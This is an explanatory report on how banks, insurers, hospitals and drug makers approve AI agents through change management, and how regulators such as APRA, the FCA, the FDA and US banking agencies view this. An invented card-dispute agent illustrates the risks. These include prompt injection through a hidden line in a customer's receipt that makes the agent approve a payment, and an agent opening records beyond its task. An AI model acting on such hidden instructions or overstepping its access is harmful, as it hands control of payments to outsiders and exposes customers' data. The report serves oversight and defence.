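# Approving AI agents in regulated organisations: what standard software release processes test and what they miss

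## How software changes are approved, and how an AI agent differs from ordinary software

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies change their software all the time, and a faulty change can stop payments or expose patients' records. To guard against this, they use a standard release process, also called change and release management, in which staff record a proposed change, assess its risk, test it, approve it, deploy it and review the result. According to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, ITIL 4, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly.

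Deploying an AI agent is a change in that sense. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. The deploying organisation, such as a bank, insurer, hospital or public body, answers to a regulator for the agent. The release process can show that organisation how the agent behaves under attack, or when it goes beyond its task, only if one of its steps checks for this.

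### The steps of a release

The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the change process into nine steps, from request to close-out. A small change might be a bank raising the payment amount above which its app asks for a second password.

When someone requests a change, a change record is opened to describe the proposal, its risk, its test results, its approvers and how to reverse it. The record is meant to keep changes traceable. It only works if the bank also restricts who can change the live system. Otherwise, as NIST points out, people can bypass the process.

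Staff then classify the change. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide, describes three classes. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure and is approved in advance. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical one. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, proportionate to its risk. An emergency change must be made as soon as possible, usually to end a serious incident, and reviewers examine it afterwards. This classification keeps trivial requests from overloading reviewers and urgent repairs from waiting for a meeting. The new password threshold would be a normal change because it weakens a control.

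The next step is impact assessment, which is meant to catch damage to things the requester had not considered. In NIST's version, the analyst works out what the change does, looks for known vulnerabilities, estimates how likely and how harmful an attack would be, and checks the effect on existing security controls. NIST gives the example of a database upgrade that switches off audit logging while it runs. Testing then confirms the predicted effects or reveals others, ideally before they affect customers.

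NIST calls for at least one authorised person, independent of the requester, to vet each change, so that no developer or administrator can both propose and approve the same change. This separation of duties guards against fraud and against the more common problem of people misjudging their own work. For significant changes, the approver is usually a change advisory board, which accepts or rejects proposals before deployment. NIST calls it a configuration control board, and both names appear in the US government's control on the subject, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. The board can be as small as two people for a simple system, and it can approve a change on condition that the team adds further safeguards.

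Authorised staff then deploy the change and warn the people it affects. They keep the previous version so that they can roll back and avoid a long outage if the new one fails. Finally, somebody verifies that the change was installed correctly, because even a sound change can open a security hole if it is installed badly. The change record stays open until this check is done.

### The rule in EU financial law

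The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes this practice a legal duty for financial firms. Article 9 (text on EUR-Lex) requires a firm to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to its information and communication technology (ICT) systems in a controlled manner. The Act's technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), set out the detailed requirements.

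Article 17 of those standards covers every change to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters. The firm has to:

- verify that the change meets its ICT security requirements;
- keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request and implement them;
- document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome;
- identify a fall-back procedure and who is responsible for it;
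- assess whether the change affects existing security measures or calls for new ones;
- document, re-evaluate and approve emergency changes after the event.

The reason given in the recitals is that changes carry risk whatever their size. Christopher Aquilina of Malta's financial regulator summarises the requirements similarly in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, saying that material changes need an impact assessment, tests before deployment and arrangements for rollback.

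Article 16 requires security tests of software packages and source code reviews that include static testing (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it). But the general aim of testing is to verify that new systems are "adequate to perform as intended". A bank could show that an agent settles disputes as intended without knowing how it handles an attachment written to mislead it. The security check in Article 17 could cover that case, but only if the bank has already written a security requirement about the agent's conduct. Article 17 also requires tests under simulated stress after significant changes, but this duty applies only to central counterparties, which guarantee trades, and central securities depositories, which hold securities, and not to banks or insurers.

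So EU law allows for proper agent tests but does not specify them. Leaving the tests unspecified is sensible for ordinary software, because the firm knows what its program is supposed to do and can write tests to match.

### What an AI agent is made of

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a whole software system rather than just a model. The language model makes the decisions, while ordinary code around it manages its actions, tracks its progress and connects it to tools and outside services.

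*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a version of the basic agent loop in its experiments. The model receives standing instructions and a task, and outputs a request to use a tool. The surrounding code runs the tool and returns the result. The model then outputs either another tool request or its final answer, and the code ends the loop after at most ten rounds. Nobody specifies in advance which tools the model will call, or in what order.

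The following example is invented, and later sections also use it. A bank deploys an AI agent to handle card disputes. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up the transactions they complain about, can refund up to £200 per case, and writes back to the customer with the outcome. It handles 2,000 cases a day. The model comes from a provider and runs on the provider's computers. A provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product to the deploying organisation.

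Everything that shapes the agent's behaviour is its agent configuration:

| Part | In the card-dispute agent | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The language model that reads each case and decides what to do | The provider |
| Instructions | The bank's written rules on which disputes qualify for a refund | The bank |
| Tools | Software for reading mail, finding transactions, paying refunds and replying | The bank and its software suppliers |
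| Permissions | Access to transaction records; refunds up to £200 | The bank |
| Memory | Notes on earlier messages in the same case | The agent, as it works |
| Data sources | Emails, attachments and transaction records | Customers, merchants and the bank |

A change record can describe most of this. Ge and colleagues note that an agent's approved baseline, the version maintainers can return to, can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as the software. But the bank does not control everything listed in the table, and customers write some of the material in the last row. That makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which text that an agent reads as data contains instructions that the agent then follows.

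### Three assumptions that an agent strains

The release process relies on three assumptions about software: that the same input gives the same output, that behaviour changes only when someone makes a recorded change, and that permissions describe what the software will do. Ordinary software occasionally breaks each of these assumptions, but an agent can break them in normal use.

A test result is worth keeping on file if the software will behave the same way again under the same conditions. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes a conventional processing step as a function, in simplified form s′ = f(s, x), where the current state s and the input x determine the next state s′. A password threshold that works when tested will therefore work the same way the next day. The paper explains that language models do not reliably behave this way,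 even on settings meant to make them deterministic. A hosting service groups requests from different users into batches as they arrive, which can cause small numerical differences in the computation that lead to a different result.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the effect on whole agents. The study ran six configurations in each of two software frameworks, ten times per combination, for 60,000 agent runs in all. Scores from identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words) to zero never reduced the variance, and for one model the variance rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. The scores measure task completion, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often an agent would do something dangerous, but they do show that one passed test is only a sample of how the agent performs.

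Software engineers have long worked with services that do not answer identically every time, and they have automated checks to handle them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that hosted language models are a harder case, because the provider publishes no specification of behaviour to test against. The deployer has to write its own. Not every variation matters, and Mandl and colleagues propose comparing only the properties that later steps of the process use. By this standard, two differently worded letters to a customer are equivalent, but a refund in one run and a refusal in the next are not.

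The assumption about recorded changes looks weaker still. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents in lending, says reviewers usually expect a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path. It then lists ways an agent on a hosted model can behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing: the provider changes the model, the settings that govern its output drift, a tool returns different data, or the stored material the agent searches changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that traditional change control would not catch a provider's new model release, because the release is not a change event inside the institution.

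DORA requires EU banks to have reporting channels that keep their management body informed of relevant planned material changes regarding their technology suppliers. A bank that uses these channels well may hear of a new model version in time to open a change record. The requirement helps much less with small adjustments that a provider does not consider material, and it does not help with shifts in what customers send.

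The gap between an agent and ordinary software seems widest in permissions, although less has been published on this point and the argument rests more on how agents work than on measurement. DORA limits access to what legitimate and approved functions require, and the Commission's standards add the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access it needs. A reviewer can read a conventional refund program's permission list and code and know fairly exactly when the program will pay. The card-dispute agent has the same permission but no code specifying when to pay. It can refund up to £200, and within that limit the model decides case by case whether to refund and how much.

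A log of tool calls is also not enough to show which actions need review. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes an agent that updates a configuration or a service connected to payments. The software that runs the agent handles this as an ordinary command, but the update may affect the company's revenue or compliance and need a named reviewer. Ge and colleagues discuss AgentRiskBOM, a tool that compares an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies from one version to the next. It would show a board that the refund limit had risen from £200 to £500. They say that checking what the agent does with that authority once it is running is a separate job.

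### Security-relevant behaviour

Security-relevant behaviour is anything an agent does, with or without an attacker involved, that exposes data, alters systems or uses authority it should not use. For example, an agent that opens the accounts of a customer's relatives to resolve a dispute has used access that its task did not require, even if nobody intended harm.

Other kinds of failure need other tests. The card-dispute agent has an accuracy problem if it misreads a date and rejects a valid claim, a bias problem if it rejects claims more often when customers write in imperfect English, and an uptime problem if it stops answering on a Saturday night. DORA requires firms to protect the availability of data as well as its authenticity, integrity and confidentiality, so a regulator may well classify an outage as a security failure. It helps to treat outages separately here because ordinary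 load tests and service monitoring already find them.

Whether a wrong action is an accuracy problem or a security problem depends on its cause as well as its result. Suppose the agent pays £200 on a claim that does not qualify. If it misread a receipt, it made a mistake. If the receipt contained a hidden line telling it to approve the claim, somebody outside the bank has taken control of a payment. The ledger entry is the same in both cases, so a quality team that samples finished cases could easily record both as errors. The distinction matters because an attacker who finds a line that works can use it again, whereas mistakes tend to be scattered across claims.

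At 2,000 cases a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases will occur about twice a day. If every case ended in a refund at the limit, the agent would pay out £400,000 in a day without exceeding its permissions. Rollback would restore the previous agent configuration, but it would not recover the money or unsend an email that contained another customer's transactions. Mandl and colleagues make the general point that when nobody can reverse or compensate for the effects of an action, the control may have to come before it.

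## How banks and insurers approve AI agents today

The bank in the card-dispute example could put its agent through the standard software release process. It could also use a separate AI review, where specialists check the model's intended use, its data, and the accuracy and fairness of its output. Large banks and insurers appear to do both, judging by what regulators in Australia and the UK found in 2025 and 2026. This has to be inferred, since nobody seems to have published a count of how many agents go through each process.

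The two reviews tend to cover different questions. In the example, the change advisory board would ask whether the agent could disrupt payments, which accounts it uses and how staff would go back to the old procedure. An AI committee would ask whether the agent treats customers fairly and whether the bank may send their emails to the provider. Each group could easily assume that the other had checked what the agent does with a receipt containing hidden instructions.

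### APRA's review of large Australian firms

The most direct evidence on the release process comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. In late 2025, it examined how a selected group of the largest of these firms were adopting AI. In April 2026, it sent its findings in a letter to every firm it supervises, so that those at an earlier stage could learn from them (APRA, 2026).

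All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying it in work such as claims triage and loan processing. They had change management and assurance in place, but APRA judged both insufficient for AI. One problem was that firms often used fragmented reviews for AI systems, which raise questions of cyber security, data governance, privacy, procurement and release management all at once. Firms also relied on samples and on point-in-time assurance, in which a firm checks a system once or at fixed intervals and assumes the result holds until the next check. APRA considers both methods poorly suited to models whose outputs vary and which can degrade over time. Few firms had continuous monitoring that would catch drift or a failed control promptly.

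APRA attributes some of this to firms treating AI risk as "just another technology". That approach is partly sound, because an agent needs a rollback plan, an access list and an independent approver, just as a payments upgrade does. But APRA objects that it leaves out what is different about AI, including adaptive behaviour, bias and privacy risk. APRA found weak controls over monitoring after deployment, changes to AI systems and their retirement.

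APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access management, the systems that decide who may use what, to non-human users such as AI agents. Their security tests also had gaps in coverage, although APRA lists prompt injection and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the common attack routes it observed. Such a firm could approve an agent with a complete change record without having tested how it responds to an attacker.

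APRA reports that AI-assisted software development is straining change and release management, because programmers use AI to write more code, faster. This has little bearing on how firms approve agents, except that the people who would review an agent already have more changes to get through. APRA also found that some staff used AI tools outside approved controls, and so without any review, and that firms often relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards instead of blocking it.

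APRA does not want firms to abandon change control. It expects them to:

- apply recognised control frameworks, including change control for AI;
- assess risk and information security before deployment and throughout the system's life;
- monitor continuously, in proportion to how critical the use is;
- keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, and involve people in high-risk decisions;
- use penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), strong control of privileged access and specific controls over agents' workflows;
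- give risk and audit teams the skills and tools to assess agents independently.

The regulator says in its letter that it will take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. The letter leaves the choice of tests to the firms. It does not specify how many attacks a bank should try on the card-dispute agent, or what failure rate should stop the release.

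APRA's evidence is better than a questionnaire in one respect, because a supervisor examined the firms rather than relying only on their self-assessments. However, the letter doesn't give the number of firms and reports its findings only as "few", "many" or "some". Most of the findings concern AI in general, and none describes an approved agent that later misbehaved. The review is good evidence that a regulator found the existing process inadequate, but it can't show how often that process approves a dangerous agent.

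### The UK survey of October 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings are based on their answers, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

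Of the 105 firms, 80% (about 84) had deployed AI agents, but only 2% (about two) had agents with broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action, and a person then decides and carries it out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

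The card-dispute agent, which pays refunds by itself, would therefore be unusual in the UK. This limits what a bank can learn from its past releases. If its earlier agents only drafted recommendations, their clean record may be due in large part to the staff who read the drafts, and those staff won't be there when an agent pays out directly. Human sign-off also doesn't prevent every problem, since an agent that only makes recommendations can still open records it has no reason to see.

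Of the respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. The second figure is the best sign that separate AI review has become normal in large parts of UK finance. But a firm could have a forum and send it only the agents that deal with customers. The figure also doesn't show whether firms require the forum's approval in addition to the change advisory board's or instead of it.

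In the survey, firms' controls were stronger before deployment than afterwards. According to Lewis Silkin, human approval, pre-deployment review and supplier checks were widespread, while ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic review were significantly less common. Legal 500 describes the finding more narrowly, as being about controls on data risk. The narrower reading is safer, and on that reading the survey does not measure every control on agents. The finding is still consistent with APRA's observation that few firms monitored their AI systems continuously.

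Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and for such systems 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. For systems built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems bought from outside. A bank whose agent runs on a provider's model may well be approving it based on tests that the provider chose and ran without the bank's tools, permissions or customers' emails.

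The survey describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The mix of respondents and the questions changed after 2024, so the rise in AI use from 75% to 86% is only a rough trend. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. The answers were also self-reported, and a firm's report that it carries out a pre-deployment review does not show what the review tests.

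Surveys elsewhere give very different figures for the use of agents. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026). Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* cites a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had gone beyond a pilot. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, put deployment at 62% in June 2026 and found that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive.

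The last figure could be consistent with the UK's 2%, despite the large gap, because the UK question was about broad autonomy and even an agent that files its own notes has some autonomy. The samples also differ. None of these figures is a sound basis for estimating how many agents can move money without a person's approval.

There is a little evidence on how the separate review works in practice. The Bank of England held roundtables with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that AI deployment was being slowed by traditional model validation methods and by cautious second-line risk teams, which check risks independently of the business. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants also see validation as under strain as agents move into core processes. Firms that want faster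 approval have an interest in complaining about these checks, but the complaint would make no sense if AI systems went live on ordinary software tests alone. It doesn't show whether the checks cover the right things.

### What the FCA found inside firms

*AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published a week before the survey came out, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and the firms that test products in its AI Lab. It is the closest UK counterpart to APRA's letter and shows poor practice that high percentages for policies and forums can hide.

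National Law Review (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving their uses of AI, or no structured approach to governance, which left gaps in their documentation and audit trails. Others deployed AI tools before setting up governance. When risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

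These findings are consistent with 94% of survey respondents having AI policies, because a firm can have a policy but no procedure that requires anyone to test an agent before it goes live. The two groups of firms also differ, and the FCA, like APRA, refers to "some firms" without counting them. Approval can clearly be missing at a regulated firm that already uses AI, but these findings don't establish that it usually is.

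One firm that the FCA cites as an example of good practice set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a panel might catch an agent that the firm should not build, but because it reviews proposals, it is less likely to find weaknesses that appear only when someone attacks the finished agent. The FCA also suggests low-risk pilots before full deployment and stronger contractual rights to hear about model updates, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Those rights would help a bank learn about changes that never reach its change record.

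Some firms had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. Others had built products around a single model with no workable alternative or exit plan, and one firm had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired. Others had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, so a check that made sense at release could have kept running after it no longer suited the system.

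The FCA also warns that human review, the most common safeguard, can create false comfort or turn into box-ticking while faults in the model or its governance remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). This matters for the survey results above because most UK agents depend on a person to take the final decision. For more autonomous systems, the FCA wants accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls in place before deployment, and encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents.

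The FCA expects firms to apply existing requirements in proportion to their size and risk, and none of this creates new rules. It took the same position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on agents published on 24 November. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds the system or buys it. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and what controls they need in real time and under stress.

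A standard change record could include the answers on autonomy and risk. Real-time control is harder to fit in because it has to keep working after the board has approved the change. In October the FCA had already said that agents need continuous and conditional assurance.

The November page also covers customers' own agents. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise such an agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the page came out in the same week that Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, where Muse can chase refunds but cannot at first read bank statements. Some of the emails the invented bank's agent reads could soon come from other agents, and a test set of only human-written emails would miss those.

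### The US exclusion

US banks have a second, long-established approval process for models, called model risk management, which might seem to cover AI agents. Experts independent enough to be objective examine a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor its performance over time. They normally validate a model before its first use. If the bank needs a model sooner, it can restrict the model or monitor it more closely until the experts have finished.

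The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011. In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

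Despite the exclusion, agents still need controls, but each bank can choose which to apply. One bank could send the card-dispute agent to its model validators, while another could treat it as purchased software and rely on its change advisory board and supplier checks. Both approaches would be consistent with SR 26-2.

The exclusion may also matter less than it appears. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. Its central test is whether a model performs as intended, much like the general aim of testing in the EU standards. A good validator might still test the agent by attacking it, but SR 26-2 would not have required this even if it had covered agents.

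When the guidance came out, the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. That joint request does not seem to have been published by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has separately published its own request about how it examines banks' IT. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agentic AI in the request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

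Examiners did not wait for new guidance. By June they had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. A further Reuters report of 13 October, carried in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), describes what the three agencies wanted to know:

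- what limits banks place on AI systems;
- how banks monitor and approve the systems' actions;
- whether they can track and audit an agent's decisions;
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- whether people remain involved in key decisions;
- how the bank can shut an autonomous system down.

These questions come much closer to security-relevant behaviour than anything in SR 26-2. A list of permissions in a change record would not answer the question about exceeding authority. However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and all three agencies declined to comment. The inquiries centred on uses such as cyber defence, so regulators may not have asked banks the same questions about customer service agents. Regulators were still gathering information and were not yet telling banks what to do.

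Three weeks later, on 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", a label that includes generative and agentic AI. The framework covers the technologies that the April guidance left out, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). It has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring, cybersecurity, human control and internal audit, and sorts agents into tiers by risk. One component is called "Model Risk Management Extensions", which suggests that the OCC sees a use for model validation methods with these technologies after all. No component has change management in its title, though one of them may still cover it.

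The OCC's framework is for examiners and creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) stresses its permissive wording, with many statements about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat this kind of AI as a separate risk category. It wants agents kept within a bank's existing risk management, but its framework supplies questions that existing reviews might omit. This is compatible with APRA's criticism, which was of firms that kept AI within their existing processes without adding such questions.

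Lawyers have begun to base advice on the framework. The law firm Polsinelli recommends approval procedures for new AI deployments and for material changes to existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. It also recommends testing whether somebody can manipulate an agent through instructions in the content it reads. A bank that followed both recommendations would add a test for prompt injection to its release process. The OCC does not require this.

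### What nobody has counted

No regulator or survey appears to have published the most useful figure, the share of agents that went live through change management alone, or the shares that went through only an AI review, both or neither. The nearest evidence is about firms rather than individual agents. APRA's large firms had change management, and 84% of the UK respondents had a central forum. Concluding from this that most agents pass through both means combining evidence from different countries and samples, and the size of APRA's group is unstated. The conclusion is plausible for large banks, weaker for insurers, for which APRA's review is the main evidence, and weaker still for small firms.

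The inventories that APRA and the FCA recommend could supply the missing figure if firms recorded which bodies approved each agent and what tests those bodies saw. Firms could also record whether an agent went back for approval when the provider released a new model version. APRA found limited evidence that firms' contracts dealt specifically with model updates, so some banks might not know that an agent needed reapproval.

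There is also no published evidence on how often reviews reject or restrict an agent, or how many pre-deployment reviews include an attempt to attack it. The FCA's review of technology change dates from 2021, before firms used agents of this kind. Incident reports may provide better data, since the FCA has confirmed that its major incident reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Nobody can say whether agents that passed two reviews behave better than agents that passed one until regulators can match those reports to how each agent was approved.

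## Approval routes in medicine, drug manufacture and government

A bank mostly decides for itself whether an agent goes live, and its supervisor examines the decision later. In medicine and government, somebody outside the project often has to agree first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that calculates drug doses before a company can sell it, and a senior official must accept the risk of a new computer system before a US government agency can use it. Because software keeps changing after approval, these sectors have had to define which changes need a second approval. Those definitions can help an organisation decide when to send an agent back for review, although regulators wrote most of them for more predictable software.

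### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

A company that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. That is slow for software, so the FDA lets companies include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, covers all three main routes to the US market. The most common is the 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

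UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, has such a plan. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 and described the plan in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A plan has three parts:

1. The company describes the planned modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of them, described specifically, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). UpDoc's list includes a new default range for blood glucose, newly approved insulin products, patient instructions in Spanish or Mandarin, and glucose readings from new sources.
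2. The company sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them. UpDoc must run automated tests on each component, on the components together and on existing functions, with a 100% pass rate. Clinical experts also review the changes, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.
3. The company assesses the impact of the modifications, including the risks they bring and how the protocol controls those risks. For a Spanish version, an obvious risk is a mistranslated question about symptoms, which could lead a patient to give the wrong answer.

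The standard release process still applies to changes made under the plan. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) reminds UpDoc that it must review, approve and document design changes internally. The company must make a new submission if it departs from the plan in a way that greatly changes the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Failing to do so would breach federal law.

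UpDoc's plan does not list a new language model among the permitted changes, so if UpDoc's supplier replaced a model, the company would have to work out whether the replacement could significantly affect safety. The plan also requires every change to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same readings and treatment plan always produce the same dose.

### Whether the FDA has authorised an agent

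UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc described the product as an agentic platform. Later that year, however, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

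The two statements may rest on different definitions of the device. The FDA's decision summary never mentions a language model. It describes a conversation service, which talks to patients, and a separate clinical service. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics infers from the FDA's records and UpDoc's patents that a language model collects the patient's readings and symptoms, while fixed code calculates the dose. The FDA might regard that code as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data. Innolitics also says UpDoc's announcement may have referred to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published.

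According to Innolitics, the main danger is that the model passes the wrong facts to the calculator, for example by missing a symptom the patient mentioned. Other features limit the damage. A clinician sets the treatment plan, the software caps how much the next dose can change, and the system locks and sends the patient to a doctor if the plan does not cover a symptom. The card-dispute agent has no such calculator, and its language model decides whether to pay. UpDoc is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would clear an agent that chose a treatment itself, and no public record shows that the agency has cleared one.

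There is little published evidence on attacks. UpDoc submitted usability studies, software tests and cybersecurity documents, and the FDA's summary lists no clinical study. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone tried to manipulate the conversation.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it should assess generative devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA doubts that companies can test every possible input, and is considering assessing devices more as hospitals assess clinicians. Under this approach, companies would first test a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. Agents would face extra tests of how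 they carry out multi-step tasks. Tests of safety behaviour could include resistance to attack, but Mintz does not list it as a separate requirement.

The discussion paper also addresses the gap in UpDoc's plan. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a company could repeat the original tests after a change, and a predetermined change control plan could set out how. The FDA asks separately about updates to models from outside suppliers, because the supplier may decide when they happen. For an agent, a plan to rerun specified tests whenever the model changes would be more useful than a list of expected changes. The company would still need to know that the model had changed, and a 100% pass rate would be harder to interpret for an agent whose results vary between identical runs.

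### Hospital agents outside the device rules

Many hospital agents will never go through FDA review, because administrative work such as booking appointments or filing records usually falls outside the device rules. The hospital approves these agents as it would other IT. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies were concentrating on uses such as administrative workflow until the FDA clarifies what it wants.

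The device rules sort products by their medical purpose, which is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do. A scheduling agent that can open every patient's record may be a bigger privacy risk than a dose calculator that sees one patient's readings. Hospitals can test for this risk themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools a lot internally, but that it is still unclear who must make sure the tools keep working well. She thinks suppliers should, but says that in her experience they don't always do so. Smaller hospitals may have fewer people to do this work.

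Some agents that treat patients can also reach them without premarket authorisation, under an FDA pilot scheme that exempts companies while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### Drug manufacture and the draft Annex 22

Medicine makers have to validate software that affects their products, which means documenting evidence that it does what they need. They write down the requirements, test the software against them, investigate failures and control later changes so that the evidence stays valid. Inspectors can ask to see the records. The EU's guidance on computerised manufacturing systems, Annex 11, was last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

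Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and an international inspection body drafted a separate annex on AI, Annex 22, which was open for consultation from 7 July to 7 October 2025 (European Commission, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). The annex had not been finalised by August 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). Scilife reports that the EMA's inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, though this was not a date for adoption.

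The draft is stricter than any of the FDA's proposals. It would exclude dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models, including generative AI and large language models, from critical manufacturing uses, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains. A dynamic model keeps learning while in use, and a probabilistic one can give different outputs for the same input. A language model that never changed would still be excluded. Setting its temperature to zero probably would not exempt it, because agents' results still varied at that setting in the experiments described earlier.

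For example, the draft would allow a frozen image classifier that gives the same result for the same photograph to check vials for cracks. It would not allow an agent to read laboratory reports and decide whether to release a batch of medicine. The draft does not rule out language models in non-critical uses. An agent that drafted training material might qualify, but the company would have to be confident that nobody would later use its output in a critical decision.

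According to IntuitionLabs, companies would have to set acceptance criteria before testing any model the draft allows, and the model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors caught 98% of cracked vials, a model that caught 97% would fail. Setting the criteria in advance stops a company from choosing a threshold after it has seen the results. A test on representative samples would not show how a language model responds to prompt injection, but the draft avoids this problem in critical uses by excluding language models from them.

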